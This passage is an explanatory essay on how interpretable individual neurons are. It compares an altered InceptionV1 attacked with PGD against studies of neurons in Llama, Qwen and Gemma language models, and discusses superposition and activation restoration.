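The essay's most favourable figure comes from an altered image classifier. Cammarata found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. In a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Das and colleagues attacked the original network, so this figure doesn't show that the labels in their study are reliable. The better-known estimate that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function comes from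 Qwen3-32B, a language model, and counts positive and negative activations separately.

The same news report quotes two critics of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of what happens inside leading models that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The altered InceptionV1 would allow an unusually good test of the idea in image classifiers, because it has the same size and training data as the original but differs in how readable its neurons are. If PGD fooled both versions equally easily, unreadable neurons would be an unlikely cause of the errors.

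More systematic studies have followed, all on language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from an Anthropic research programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about a password-cracking tool and about the Gospels. In both, it makes the model more likely to write "John", the name of the tool and of the author of the fourth Gospel.

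Image researchers could borrow this approach. A neuron that responds to both blue birds and snakes may have a single effect on later layers, and that effect matters more to an error than the variety of things that activate the neuron. The 1% figure doesn't apply to PGD, because it comes from another kind of network and from ordinary text instead of inputs optimised to produce unusual combinations of features.

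A network can have readable neurons and still depend on a great many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons in language models as sparse and predictable. In the one model used for this measurement, keeping the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the relevant parts of each layer raised the loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons for each word or word fragment than the smallest did, but about 20 times as many in total. If image classifiers behave similarly, fully explaining one error could involve more neurons than a person can follow, even if each neuron is clear.

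Restoring activations doesn't require readable neurons, because a researcher can restore a direction as easily as a single neuron, but superposition still limits what the result can show. In the four-class example, restoring the first of the two hidden numbers to its benign value of 0.5 brings back the correct label and gives an R of two thirds. But that number fell from 0.5 to 0.42 both because the attack removed evidence for class 1 and because it added evidence for class 3, and the researcher can't separate these two effects from the hidden layer alone. To learn that class 3 was involved, the researcher would have to intervene at the input, where the two kinds of evidence are still separate.
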